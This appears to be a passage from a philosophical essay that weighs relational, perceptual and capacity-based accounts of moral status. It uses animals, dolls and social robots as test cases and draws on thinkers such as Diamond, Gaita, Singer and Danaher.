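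This reply shows that they aren't being inconsistent, since a relationist can accept that a dog's wagging tail has something to do with our friendship with dogs. But it doesn't answer Nyholm's point. A driver may brake before forming any belief about what is in the road, but whether there was good reason to brake still depends on what was there. Similarly, we may respond to the crab before we have thought about its capacities, but that doesn't make them irrelevant to whether we responded well.

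The appeal to Kant proves too much. The old doll's eyes appear to follow its owner across the room, but when she takes the head off, it appears to be hollow. Any sensible person would use the second appearance to correct the first. If relationists accept this correction, they are back to investigating what a thing is like and what it can do, with all the usual uncertainty. Otherwise, they have no grounds for giving the cat's gaze more weight than the doll's.

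The accusation about projection is partly right. Slaveholders had a strong motive to conclude, after the fact, that the people they enslaved were deficient in reason. But that belief was also false, and we can say so only because those people could in fact reason. A belief's origin may give us reason to doubt it, but we still have to check the belief against the facts.

In *The Moral Status of Social Robots*, Showler (2024) thinks the two camps have reached an impasse and tries to reconcile them pragmatically. One possible compromise is that relations explain why people notice some moral patients and miss others, while capacities determine whether people are right about moral status. That would preserve most of what is valuable in *Facing Animals*, but our responses would be at best evidence of moral status, which is much less than the paper argues for.

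### Whose relation is it?

Gunkel objects to older theories because in them humans set the standard for moral status and then act as "both judge and jury". Barrow argues that the relational view has the same fault, since a human still assesses each relationship and decides whether to admit the other to the moral community. Barrow cites a review in which Coeckelbergh remarks that Gunkel wants to avoid human domination yet thinks it is up to us to decide. Sætra adds that these "relations" are strangely one-sided, because nothing that happens inside the robot affects them. He allows that the view avoids human chauvinism, since it doesn't rank humans above everything else, but he still calls it human-centred.

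Gunkel and Coeckelbergh maintain that their approach doesn't have to make humans the moral reference point. It's hard to see how this can be right if moral status depends on "how we decide to respond". Some dependence on the human point of view is harmless. Singer learned what pain is from being human, but if a crab is in pain, its pain doesn't depend on Singer or on anybody's relationship with it. On the relational view, the crab's moral status itself depends on us, which is a much more worrying way of putting humans at the centre.

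*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) includes this dependence on human recognition among its five main objections, along with the exclusion of AI systems that are not social. Animals present the same problem. Most crabs never meet a person, and it would be odd if this alone meant that nothing done to them could matter for their own sake. A relationist could reply that fishing and warming seas connect us even to these crabs, but in that sense we are also connected to the gravel they walk on, so the connection can't be what gives the crabs a moral status that the gravel lacks.

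Barrow also complains that the view gives too little guidance. He describes a group of soldiers who held a funeral for their military robot, Boomer, and awarded it two medals. Other robots of the same model would not have received this treatment, and a person who knew nothing of Boomer's service would have no reason to treat it this way. A similar problem arises if a stranger mistreats a family's Jibo, a home robot that its makers advertised as something between a thing and a family member. The stranger has no relationship with Jibo, so Barrow asks on what grounds a relationist could condemn him. A being's moral status should give everyone a reason to treat it well. Coeckelbergh's social facts help a little, since the stranger may belong to a society that recognises the robot's place in a home, but they don't help when two societies disagree.

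This may not be a great loss in Jibo's case, but it is more serious in Wilbur's. Suppose the family sells him to a neighbour who has never heard his name and knows him by the number on his ear tag. If the name and the children's affection gave him his moral status, it's unclear what status he would have after the sale.

A criticism from the other direction is that the view has moved too far from Levinas. In *A Friendly Critique of Levinasian Machine Ethics*, Gamez (2022) likes starting from norms instead of from facts about what things are. But he thinks that Gunkel's version would have to become more Levinasian to succeed, and that this would have undesirable consequences under digital and surveillance capitalism. For Levinas, the other person's demand binds me whatever I decide, so it makes little sense to say that moral status depends on my decision. Restoring the unconditional demand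 would solve that problem, but it would also give a great deal of power to any company that could build a product which seemed to make such a demand. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's 2025 replies don't address this difficulty. Gamez would turn to the ethics of design to change the forms of moral life that people share.

### What we owe to things that people love

Müller thinks it would be wrong to step on his pencil, his teddy bear or the flag of his football club. These objects deserve consideration because he has moral status and cares about them, and he is willing to call this a "derived moral status". He compares it to written symbols, which have meaning only because people mean something by them. He also thinks that we may judge people for how they treat things even when nobody else is affected. A man who deliberately stamps on his own teddy bear shows a lack of self-respect, and perhaps how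 we treat objects influences how we treat animals and other people.

Derived moral status is really a reason to treat a thing well for somebody else's sake, like the reason not to burn a child's favourite doll. But it explains many of the cases that make the relational view appealing. The soldiers were not foolish to bury Boomer, and anyone who laughed at the funeral would have wronged them. The castaway's volleyball also deserves some consideration, as long as the castaway cares about it.

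Relations can also create duties towards beings that already have moral status. Sætra mentions the philosopher Clare Palmer, who holds that our actual interactions with others give us responsibilities towards them. A woman who takes in a dog has a duty to feed it, but she has no duty to feed every fox that crosses her garden. It would still be wrong for her to torture a fox. Her history with the dog explains why she owes it more than she owes the fox, without implying that the fox needs a relationship with someone to have moral status.

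So Müller's concession works well for blankets but badly for pigs. When a child outgrows a security blanket, her parents can throw it away without wronging anyone, because her attachment was the only reason to keep it. If she outgrows Wilbur the pig, her affection no longer gives anyone a reason to protect him, but kicking him still hurts him.

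## The view that the response perceives someone who is really there

On this view, the sense that something has a face is a way of noticing a moral patient, much as hearing a creak overhead is a way of noticing that someone is upstairs. If kicking Wilbur still hurts him after the child has lost interest in him, then her affection didn't make him a moral patient, though it may have been how she found out that he was one. The view implies that Wilbur mattered before anyone named him, and that a neighbour who sees only his ear tag has failed to notice this.

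Philosophers have reached this view by two separate routes. Some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein think that we respond to others as people before we have any theory of what they can do, and that we would not understand what a person is without such responses. Some philosophers of emotion make the more modest claim that feelings represent values roughly as eyesight represents colours, and can therefore justify beliefs about what matters.

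### An attitude towards a soul

John Stuart Mill thought he had to work out whether other people were alive or automatons from their resemblance to himself. Säätelä, in *Human Beings and Automatons*, suggests that Wittgenstein may have had Mill in mind when he wrote of a friend, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." Wittgenstein contrasted this attitude with an opinion that the friend has a soul.

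An attitude shows in how people treat someone, and losing it would change them too, whereas they can change an opinion and otherwise go on as before. When a friend cuts his finger, we wince and look for a plaster, without first inferring from his grimace that he is in pain. Wittgenstein thought that the sentence "He isn't an automaton" could give almost no information to anyone who had met the friend in the ordinary way. He also suggested trying to think of the children in the street as mere automatons. The words either lose their meaning or produce an uncanny feeling, and nobody can keep the idea up for long while dealing with other people.

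This is persuasive about friends and children. The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita extends it to dogs, and Publishers Weekly's review of his book *The Philosopher's Dog* quotes him as saying that there is "no room for serious doubt" that dogs have sensations. In another review, Tim Dare explains that, in Gaita's view, we get the concepts of a person, a thought and a feeling from our dealings with others, and we don't infer from evidence that others have minds.

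But the crab in the restaurant tank fails Wittgenstein's own test, because a diner would learn something if a biologist told him that the crab was not an automaton, and he might order something else. The diner can therefore have an opinion about whether the crab is an automaton, and evidence can bear on that opinion.

The remark also makes it hard to see how an attitude could be mistaken. Wittgenstein noted that an opinion can be wrong, and wondered what an error in an attitude would look like. In his lectures, according to his student Norman Malcolm, he imagined a tribe who thought their slaves had no feelings, even though the slaves had human bodies and spoke the same language. If a slave screamed in agony from a mortal injury, no master would look away in horror, any more than if the ceiling had fallen on a printing press. Säätelä thinks it is inappropriate to call this an error. The masters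 lack a whole web of human relationships rather than information, and they are so alien that we may not even be able to criticise them morally.

That concedes too much to the masters. They think the slave feels nothing when the slave is in agony, so they are wrong about at least one fact, the one that matters most to the slave. An attitude can be a discovery only if it can also be mistaken. Säätelä denies that our attitudes decide what things are, and says that his attitude doesn't make a fly a living creature. But then anyone who took the fly for a speck of dirt would be wrong about it.

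### Why we do not eat our dead

The American philosopher Cora Diamond used this way of thinking to criticise Peter Singer and Tom Regan. In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Diamond (1978) wrote as a vegetarian who found the usual arguments for vegetarianism obtuse. According to those arguments, eating animals but not human beings whose mental capacities are no greater shows that we are prejudiced in favour of our own species.

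Diamond thinks a being's capacities are the wrong place to start. We don't eat our amputated limbs or our dead, even when the dead were killed in a car accident and their flesh might be first class. A corpse has no capacities and nothing can hurt it, so our refusal can't come from respect for what it can feel or do. Diamond also rejects the explanation that we refuse out of concern for the living, who would hate to think of somebody eating them one day. She replies that the thought distresses them because of what it is to eat a dead person. By contrast, the pain of having a toe stamped on explains why the stamping is wrong.

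She then applies the example to her fellow vegetarians. If the only objection to eating a cow is that someone had to hurt or kill it, a vegetarian should be happy to eat a cow killed by lightning. The argument from capacities therefore doesn't lead us to think of cows the way we think of people, as not something to eat. It also doesn't explain why a funeral is appropriate for a two-day-old child but not for a puppy.

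Diamond thinks we learn what a human being is partly through how we treat people and animals, rather than learning it first and then working out how to treat them. We give people names, bury them, and sit with them "at a table where WE eat THEM", the animals. When Gradgrind, the schoolmaster in Dickens's *Hard Times*, calls a pupil "Girl number twenty", Diamond thinks he lives, or would like to live, in a world where a human being is not something to be named. She distinguishes this from stealing the girl's inheritance, which would deprive her of something she has an interest in.

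Diamond thinks of animals as "fellow creatures", an idea she takes from a Walter de la Mare poem about a titmouse that comes for a nut and flies away again. De la Mare calls the bird "this tiny son of life". A fellow creature has its own life to lead and will lose it, as we will, and we may seek its company or take pity on it. People who think of animals this way often still eat them, but they usually believe in hunting them fairly or raising them without ill-treatment, and they don't think of a pig as a stage in the production of pork.

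Diamond's best example of how the response works is from George Orwell. In the Spanish Civil War, he could not bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot Fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Diamond observes that such a sight doesn't compel everyone. Another soldier might have fired, while understanding why Orwell could not. Although Orwell hadn't discovered any new capacity in the man, it is natural to say that he saw something true that he had missed while thinking of him as a "Fascist".

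Diamond has no quarrel with people who become vegetarians so that they can meet a cow's eyes, but she thinks they are imaginatively reading into the cow something like the expectations that other human beings have of us. She also denies that it is simply a fact that a titmouse has a life, since saying so expresses a relation to titmice. These remarks bring her close to the view that our responses constitute moral status. But she also says that people who keep slaves are not treating the slaves as what, in a way, they are, which sounds much more like a failure to perceive something.

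The American philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that our practices about what we eat may be wrong. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) borrows a story from Herodotus in which King Darius summoned some Greeks, who burned their dead, and some Callatians, who ate their dead fathers. Each group was horrified by the other's custom. McMahan would not eat his own dog if it died naturally, because he thinks respect for the dog forbids it. But he would try to eat a piece of a human corpse if a lunatic threatened to kill the dog otherwise. He adds that many earlier societies were mistaken to see no reason to respect the corpses of outsiders. If the concepts we learned as children carry our ancestors' moral views, we can form better concepts.

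Diamond's example shows that we care about more than present capacities, and Gleeson (2008), in *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond*, uses Diamond's paper to defend the moral importance of being human. But it is an odd example for showing that a response perceives someone who is there, because with a corpse the response continues after the person has gone. We may be honouring the person who died, which is a good reason not to eat the corpse but doesn't make it a moral patient.

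Diamond admits that her approach is useless with a person who has no fellow-creature response. She thinks Singer's abstract principle wouldn't move such a person either. She may be right about persuasion, but a man who feels nothing for pigs could still be wrong about them, and Diamond's approach does little to explain what his mistake would be.

### The nun on the ward

Gaita worked in a psychiatric hospital as a student in the 1960s. Doctors thought the patients on his ward were incurable, and most of their friends and relations had stopped visiting long ago. Gaita admired the few psychiatrists who worked devotedly for them and spoke of their inalienable dignity. Then a nun came and talked to the patients. Her voice, her face and the way she held her body showed him that the psychiatrists had been condescending, and so had he. They had sincerely said that the patients were their equals,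 but deep down they had not believed it.

In *A Common Humanity* (1999), Gaita concludes that "the purity of the love proved the reality of what it revealed". He concedes that he has no independent justification for the nun's attitude, and that someone looking for one will think his reasoning is circular. In *The Moral Philosophy of Raimond Gaita and Some Questions of Method* (2009), Wynn tries to make this less strange. On Wynn's reading, Gaita first learned that it is possible to treat such patients as equals. Only an example could teach him that, since no list of the patients' qualities would settle whether a human being could really do it. He then saw, without further argument, that this was also the right way to treat them. Wynn adds that nobody could have such a relationship with a stone, so we can learn something about the patients from the mere possibility of it.

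But someone could speak to a doll with all the nun's tenderness and no condescension. Gaita would presumably call this sentimental. He discusses a woman who buries her dog in a dog cemetery, puts up a monument and lights a candle for it every year. We can correct any false beliefs she has about what dogs can do. If she has none, Gaita thinks sentimentality is itself the fault in her thinking, and that we can't set it aside and ask whether her beliefs are true.

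Gaita allows for mistakes, but it is hard to tell pure love from sentimental love by looking only at the love. We know that tenderness towards a doll is misplaced because we know what dolls are. We also know that the patients were people, whom condescension could hurt and kindness could comfort, and Gaita's confidence in the nun may owe more to this knowledge than he admits.

McMahan suspects that Gaita's view makes moral status something we create. In *The Philosopher's Dog*, Gaita writes that our ethics rests at its deepest point on an idea of individuality that is groundless and "formed from our attachments". McMahan asks whether anything we love deeply enough would then become precious. He also imagines loving a pet garden snail called Cecil, and says it would be irrational to make great sacrifices for him, because even one-sided love needs an appropriate object.

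Cordner (2025), in *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love*, thinks this misreads Gaita, who never held that the nun's love gave the patients their worth. Cordner compares her love with what the psychologist Erich Fromm called mother's love, in which a child feels loved simply "because I am" and not for being clever or good. To the child, this love affirms a value he already has, which his mother didn't invent and he didn't earn by having the right features. Cordner thinks McMahan overlooks this possibility by assuming that moral status must come either from our caring or from some objective feature.

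If Cordner is right, Gaita and McMahan agree that our practices do not confer moral status. McMahan argues, against another Wittgensteinian, Stephen Mulhall, that if they did, the disabled people whom earlier generations hid away in dismal institutions had less moral status than they would have today. On Cordner's reading, Gaita can also reject that conclusion, because the patients had their full worth before the nun walked in.

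This worth may still depend on what the patients were like. A mother may love her son no less after an accident takes away his speech. But if somebody secretly replaced him with a lifelike doll, there would be nobody there for her to love, however unconditional her love was. Gaita himself appeals to features when he discusses animals. He thinks they have the relevant individuality only in a weaker form and that insects have none. The philosopher Val Plumwood criticises him for drawing such a sharp line between human and animal minds. McMahan points out that Gaita explains animals' lesser status by their lack of reason, interests and desires, just after denying that these could explain our status.

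Another Wittgensteinian example suggests that someone can recognise a person's claim to help without feeling warmth towards them. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite pass a wounded man on the road and a Samaritan stops to help. *Of Nuns, Saints and Samaritans* (Aldrin Salskov and Strammer 2026) discusses Peter Winch's view that the Samaritan sees directly that he must help. Howard Mounce objected that the priest might likewise have felt that he must get away. Martin Gustafsson imagined a Samaritan who worries about being late home, finds the wounded man unpleasant, and helps him anyway while cursing his luck. Aldrin Salskov and Strammer reply that a wholehearted Samaritan is better, because only the man's predicament guides him. He is morally better, but the grumbling Samaritan has also recognised the man's claim. Mounce's priest shows that a strong sense of what the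 situation demands can be wrong.

### An argument from how things seem

Some philosophers of emotion, including Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring, model emotions on perceptions. On this theory, a hiker's fear of a bear presents the bear as fearsome, just as her eyes present it as brown. Tappolet (2016) defended the comparison in *Emotion and Perception* by listing the similarities. Emotions and perceptions are both about things, arise without our choosing them, can be correct or incorrect, and can persist against our better judgement. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them. Likewise, the old doll's owner still feels that it is watching her, although she knows its head is hollow.

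In *The Receptive Theory*, Tappolet (2023) now accepts that emotions are not strictly perceptions, since they have no sense organ and the hiker has to see or hear the bear before she can fear it. She compares them instead to the rough sense of number that even pigeons have, which represents how many things there are without belonging to any one sense. She still thinks that an emotion can represent its object as having a value without the person judging that it does.

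The American philosopher Michael Huemer supplies the other half of the argument, a principle that he calls phenomenal conservatism. If something seems to a person to be so, that gives him at least some justification for believing it, unless he has a reason not to. Combined with the theory of emotion, the principle yields an argument about the walker and the cow:

1. It seems to the walker that the cow is someone whom it would be wrong to hurt.
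2. If something seems to a person to be so, he has some justification for believing it, as long as nothing defeats that justification.
3. Nothing defeats it here.
4. The walker therefore has some justification for believing that the cow is a moral patient.

This is a much weaker claim about the feeling than Gaita's. The walker's impression might be wrong, and he might later give it up, but while he has it, it is reasonable for him to leave the cow alone.

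The first premise combines a claim about the cow's mind with a claim about value. Tappolet's theory concerns only the claim about value, because she thinks emotions represent things as fearsome, disgusting, admirable and so on. So tenderness might represent the cow as worth caring for without representing it as conscious. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* also challenges perceptual theorists in general to explain why a feeling represents the particular value it does. This is especially hard to explain for soul-seeing, since Carlsmith was unsure what soul-seeing is an impression of.

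### When a feeling needs reasons of its own

Huemer defends the second premise by arguing that we can't do without it. Anyone who refused to trust how things seem couldn't check their eyesight or memory, because every check also relies on how things seem. Many philosophers accept this for eyesight but doubt that it extends to emotion.

Michael Brady, who developed his objection in *Emotional Insight* (2013), points out that we ask for reasons for emotions in a way that we don't for perceptions. If a man says that a bus is red and is asked how he knows, he can answer that he sees it. If he says that a dog is dangerous, "I'm afraid of it" is a poor answer, and we expect him to mention its teeth or say that it bit the postman. Tappolet concedes this difference, since it makes sense to ask her friend François why he is afraid of the bear, but not why he sees it as brown. Brady thinks that fear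 is valuable mainly because it keeps our attention on the dog until we find out whether it is dangerous. What we find out then justifies our belief, and the fear adds no further justification.

The diner's daughter might say there is somebody in the tank. If her father asked why she thought so, she would probably say the crab backed away from the hand and raised its claws. That reason is about the crab's behavior, so her father can weigh it without feeling anything himself.

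People sometimes notice more than they can put into words. An experienced nurse may feel alarmed about a patient before she can name a symptom, and her alarm is a good reason to call a doctor because such alarms have often turned out to be right. Nobody has a similar record for the sense that a crab is someone, because nobody has been able to check whether that sense is right.

Brady's objection is weaker when the question is only about value. If nobody had ever found anything funny, research into jokes would never reveal which ones were. Perhaps we similarly need feelings to understand why pain matters. The daughter's pity may then be redundant as evidence that the crab is in pain, but still give us a reason to think that any pain it has is bad and worth preventing.

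Susanna Siegel raises a different problem, about where an experience comes from. In her example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. This belief makes his ordinary expression look angry to her, and she takes that look as confirmation. Siegel thinks Jill's belief is no better supported than before, since otherwise it would have produced its own evidence.

Wishes can have the same effect. A man who longs for company may find that his robot vacuum cleaner looks pleased to see him. A hungry diner may be slow to see the animal in the tank as someone. Gaita describes racists who can't see the depth of other people's grief. Tappolet gives the milder example of a hiker who badly wants to see a bear up close and so is less likely to feel overwhelming fear when one appears. She also notes that upbringing shapes what people tend to fear.

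Upbringing shapes how we respond to animals. Diamond cites Susan Isaacs, who wrote in 1930 that adults give children confused lessons about animals. They tell children to be kind to animals and are horrified when children are cruel, but also let them see people kill spiders and hear about unwanted kittens being disposed of. In another of de la Mare's poems, a child weeps over a dead hare on the kitchen table, runs out to watch some soldiers go by, and comes back asking to see it skinned.

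Not every influence of this kind can disqualify a feeling, or no feeling would count as evidence. Some influences improve perception. An experienced shepherd may see that a sheep is frightened when a visitor doesn't. Her experience shapes what she sees, but it came from watching how real sheep behave. The lonely man's wish for company was not shaped by anything in his vacuum cleaner. Siegel's objection therefore gives us a reason to ask how someone came by a feeling, as a debunking argument would on a larger scale.

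### What could defeat the impression

The third premise is plainly false for the doll. The owner knows that nothing in its head could see or feel, so she has no more reason to believe the doll is watching her than to believe that the lines she has measured are unequal. Nothing similar counts against the impression in the cow's case, since a vet who examined the cow would find a brain, nerves and the ordinary signs of pain. The evidence about the crab is still in dispute, so the brief impression of somebody in the tank may still be slight evidence that somebody is there.

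The feelings about the cow and the doll may be equally vivid. We tell the two cases apart by knowing what cows and dolls are like. Even sympathetic writers rely on such knowledge to correct mistakes. *The Affective Turn in Animal Ethics* (Acampora, 2023) describes the work of Lori Gruen, who treats empathy with animals as a kind of moral perception but accepts that it can overestimate or underestimate what an animal is going through. Her remedy is to gather information, reflect critically, and consult people with experience, including scientists.

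The principle is also lopsided, because it gives some support to the daughter, who feels that somebody is in the tank, but not automatically to her father, who feels nothing. It may not seem to him either that somebody is there or that nobody is. A man who opens the fridge and sees no milk has good reason to think there is none, because he would have seen it. The father can reason this way only if he has some ground for thinking that he would feel something if the crab were someone.

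Under Huemer's principle, the "some justification" that a feeling provides can be any amount, including very little. Someone can have a slight reason to believe that crabs matter and stronger reasons to believe that they don't.

### Fitting feelings and good ones

People often defend the sense of a face by praising it, saying that it makes us gentler or that a person without it would be a monster. In a 2000 paper, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson showed what is wrong with arguing from such praise. A cruel joke may be funny even though it would be wrong to laugh. Concluding from the cruelty that the joke isn't funny is what they call the moralistic fallacy. The joke determines whether amusement is fitting, but many other things also affect whether it is good to be amused.

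Whether a feeling is useful doesn't settle whether it perceives someone who is really there. Feeling tenderly towards his doll may do a small boy good, since he may be a kinder father one day, but it doesn't make the doll someone. A surgeon should not feel much discomfort as she cuts, though her patient is certainly someone. And if Orwell's commanding officer had complained that soldiers can't do their job if they see fellow creatures in the enemy's trenches, he might have been right, but that wouldn't have shown that the man holding up his trousers wasn't a fellow creature.

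This also weakens Gaita's argument. The nun's love was beautiful and put the psychiatrists to shame, but a love can be admirable for reasons that don't make it accurate. Gaita would deny that we can separate the two here, because he thinks the purity of her love includes seeing the patients truly. But then we can't be sure her love was pure until we know that she saw them truly, so its purity can't be the proof that she did.

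### Moral status as meriting a response

In the 1980s, the British philosophers John McDowell and David Wiggins looked for a position between the claim that our responses create values and the claim that values have nothing to do with us. McDowell compared values with colours. To call a tomato red is, roughly, to say that it would look red to people with ordinary eyesight in good light. Redness therefore involves how things look to us, but a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, and someone who sees it under green light may get its colour wrong.

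Unlike colours, values depend on which responses a thing merits, not on which it causes. A harmless spider isn't dangerous even if it terrifies everybody in the house. On this view, a being is a moral patient if it merits care, respect or a reluctance to hurt it. The doll with the glass eyes doesn't merit the response it gets from its owner. Odysseus failed to respond in such a way to the slave girls he hanged, although they merited it.

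This allows for both over-attribution and under-attribution, which the relational view could not easily do. It also explains why the feeling might be informative. A person with a good sense of humour is a fairly reliable guide to what is funny, even though being funny depends partly on how jokes strike people like us. Wiggins thought that a response and the property it responds to develop together. People start by laughing at some things, argue about examples, and gradually refine both their sense of humour and their idea of what is funny. Perhaps people have done something similar with cruelty to animals.

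The account is circular. It explains moral status by saying that a being merits a certain response, and that response is to treat the being as having moral status. McDowell and Wiggins accept this because they are trying to show how the two ideas depend on each other, not to define one without the other. Similarly, nobody can explain what red is without mentioning how red things look. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't help the diner work out whether the crab has moral status.

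Merit also can't mean only that the response would be a good thing to have. If a madman threatened to blow up a train unless everyone on it loved his teapot, the passengers would have an excellent reason to love it, but the teapot still wouldn't merit love. The reason has to come from the thing itself, as when a dog merits fear because of its teeth and temper. So whether the crab merits the response depends again on whether it can suffer or has aims of its own.

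McDowell could accept this and say that the capacity to suffer makes a being merit concern, but that only people who already feel concern can understand why suffering should call for it. A being with intellect but no feelings might learn everything about a crab's nerves and still not understand why anybody minded. This would preserve much of what Diamond wanted to protect, since our grasp of what suffering means would still depend on pity and on a sense of life and loss. But a diner who already minds about suffering understands why it calls for concern, and needs to know whether going into the pot hurts the crab.

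## The view that capacities settle moral status

On the capacity view, a crab's moral status depends on its capacities, such as whether it can suffer, and not on how anyone feels about it. Suppose a diner feels nothing when he looks at the face of a crab about to be boiled, while his daughter pities it. If the crab can suffer, the diner owes it some consideration despite his indifference. His daughter's pity is kind but mistaken if the crab has no morally relevant capacity. Their feelings are at best clues to its moral status, and there may be much better ones.

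Jeremy Bentham gave the view its best-known statement in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and he hoped that people would one day say the same about the number of an animal's legs. He considered drawing the line at reason or speech, but noted that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby. He settled on the capacity to suffer, which the horse and the baby share.

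In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argues for the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. The principle doesn't require us to treat every animal alike. A slap that a horse barely notices could badly hurt a baby, so it is worse to slap the baby. Jones (2022), in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, counts anxiety and fear as forms of sentience alongside pain, so a crab that felt no pain but was frightened of the hand in its tank would still deserve consideration under Singer's principle.

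Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that this left out the value of the animals themselves. On the simplest utilitarian view, animals are like cups, and only the pleasure or pain inside them has value. Nothing of value is lost if a farmer painlessly kills a happy pig and replaces it with an equally happy one. Regan held that an animal also has value in itself if it is a "subject-of-a-life". Such a being has wants, feelings, memories and some sense of its own future. It acts to get what it wants, and its life can go well or badly for it whether or not it is useful to anyone else. Regan thought all such beings have equal value, so nobody may use them as mere resources, and he was confident that normal mammals qualify by the age of one. Wilbur would then pass both Singer's test and Regan's. A crab might pass only Singer's, since an animal can presumably feel pain without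 any sense of its future. It could still have moral status, because Regan didn't claim that his test was the only way to qualify.

Neither of them required a being to reason about its own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains the problem with such a requirement. If a significant number of human beings lack self-consciousness and practical rationality, and we may not experiment on them, then an animal's lack of those attributes can't by itself justify experimenting on it. Cora Diamond would say that this argument goes wrong by looking for the attribute that protects human beings. But anyone who agrees with her still has to explain why a pig should get less protection than a human being.

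### What counts as a relevant difference

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, put that demand at the centre of an argument that doesn't require a choice between Singer and Regan:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must account for this.
2. Some possible artificial intelligences do not differ in any relevant way from human beings.
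3. Those possible artificial intelligences therefore deserve a similar degree of moral consideration.

The first premise is useful well beyond robots. Schwitzgebel and Garza derive the Difference Test from it, under which anyone who ranks one kind of being above another should be able to point to the difference that justifies the ranking. A man who eats pork but would be appalled to eat a dog can say that he has lived with dogs and not with pigs. That may explain what he owes his own dog, but it doesn't explain why a strange dog should have more moral status than a strange pig.

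The test needs an account of which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties directly affect moral status. On their view, a being's body and the material of its brain matter only through their effects on how it thinks, feels and lives with others.

On this view, charm doesn't affect moral status. Suppose that two lambs are equally afraid of the sheepdog, but one has white wool and large eyes and the other is half bald from mange. Visitors want to pick up the first one because of how they react to its looks, not because more can go well or badly for it. Size doesn't affect moral status directly either, since a boy doesn't gain any with each inch he grows. It may matter indirectly, because a tiny animal has room for fewer nerve cells and might feel less, but then its status depends on what it feels. A human-looking face is also irrelevant,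 since a man who loses his in a fire has the same moral status as before, and a shop-window dummy with perfect features has none.

At Disneyland, Schwitzgebel watched a show with Honda's robot ASIMO, which is about four feet tall, with big dark eyes behind a sort of astronaut's visor and a nervous, crouching run that he found adorable. By the end, he thought he would be very reluctant to blow its head off with a shotgun, though he might rather have enjoyed doing this to his laptop. Yet he and Garza assume that the robot has no more capacity for joy or suffering than the laptop has, so he himself could not name a difference to justify his reluctance.

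Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposal counts social properties, so it might let charm affect moral status. The prettier lamb is more likely to get a name and a place in the kitchen, which are social facts about it. Schwitzgebel and Garza leave open which social properties count, and they admit that they are worried by the idea that other people's opinions of a being's status might be among them. But a place in the kitchen can give the family extra duties to one lamb without making it all right to kick the other, as with the woman's dog and the foxes in her garden.

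Schwitzgebel and Garza use a thought experiment against the view that species matters in itself. Imagine that some members of our society turn out to have artificial brains, which neither they nor their friends had suspected. They have the same thoughts, feelings and friendships as everybody else. Schwitzgebel and Garza think, plausibly, that it would be a cruel mistake to lower their moral status on discovering this. But the example relies on our reaction to an imagined friend, and elsewhere in the paper they warn that moral intuition may break down when applied to very unfamiliar minds. So the capacity view still relies partly on intuition, and concern for suffering may itself rest on feeling. But the view uses intuition to judge what matters once the facts about a being are given, not to find out those facts.

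### Two teddy bears and a child

Carlsmith's rescuer, who saves two teddy bears from a fire instead of one child, shows the harm that misplaced care can do. If the bears had the same moral status as the child, saving the two of them would be defensible, and some people would call it a duty. The rescuer may be brave and tender, and has counted correctly, but a single mistake about what a teddy bear is makes the rescue a catastrophe.

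Carlsmith also imagines people who never cure smallpox because they worry that their pipettes and petri dishes might be moral patients. "It can seem virtuous to be profligate with care," he writes, but more care in one direction usually means less in another. He has some sympathy for animists, who find spirit in everything, and points out that they have to choose too. Jain monks sweep insects out of their path but leave the pebbles. Someone who insists that nothing is a mere doll still has to explain why the child should be rescued from the fire before the doll.

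Hardly anyone would make the teddy-bear mistake, because a teddy bear does nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a more believable version, in which the robot ASIMO and a human stranger fall overboard. ASIMO cries out that it is dying. A passenger who thinks the robot can suffer rescues it, and the stranger drowns.

The bear case has limits. There is usually no fire, and tucking a bear into bed takes nothing from anyone. A rescuer could also know that the bears contain only stuffing and simply love them more than the child. That rescuer would have done something dreadful, but without over-attributing moral status, and no information about bears would have changed the decision. The case counts against people who would infer from their tenderness that the bears have a moral claim.

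### Judging by behaviour

If the feeling is a poor guide, something else has to tell us which beings have the capacities. Relationists object that nobody can observe what goes on inside another being. John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), agrees, and concludes that we should go by behaviour. His argument is short:

1. If a robot behaves roughly like another being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
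2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
3. It can therefore be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher calls the theory behind the first premise "ethical behaviourism". It borrows the method of psychologists who studied only what they could observe, but doesn't deny that minds exist. He accepts that sentience may be what gives a dog its moral status, but argues that our reason for believing the dog is sentient is that it yelps and recoils from things that hurt it. He counts brain activity as behaviour in a broad sense, but thinks that even brain scans depend on ordinary behaviour, because neuroscientists find out which pattern of activity goes with pleasure by asking people in the scanner what they are feeling.

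If a robot shows the same patterns we rely on in the dog's case, consistency requires us either to accept similar duties to the robot or to stop relying on those patterns for the dog. If we picked new patterns, a robot might come to show those too. Danaher asks us to imagine learning that a husband or wife of twenty years is an alien from Andromeda with a silicon-based biology. It would be cruel to conclude that this loving person no longer mattered.

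The second premise depends on how much behaviour we demand. Matching a competent adult human is a high standard, but many people already think that chickens and mice have some moral status, and a chicken does far fewer things than a person does. Danaher thought in 2020 that robots might soon match such animals, if they hadn't already. He leaned towards a low standard because he thought it worse to leave out a being that deserves concern than to include one that doesn't. He added, though, that only detailed inquiry could show whether any actual robot had met that standard.

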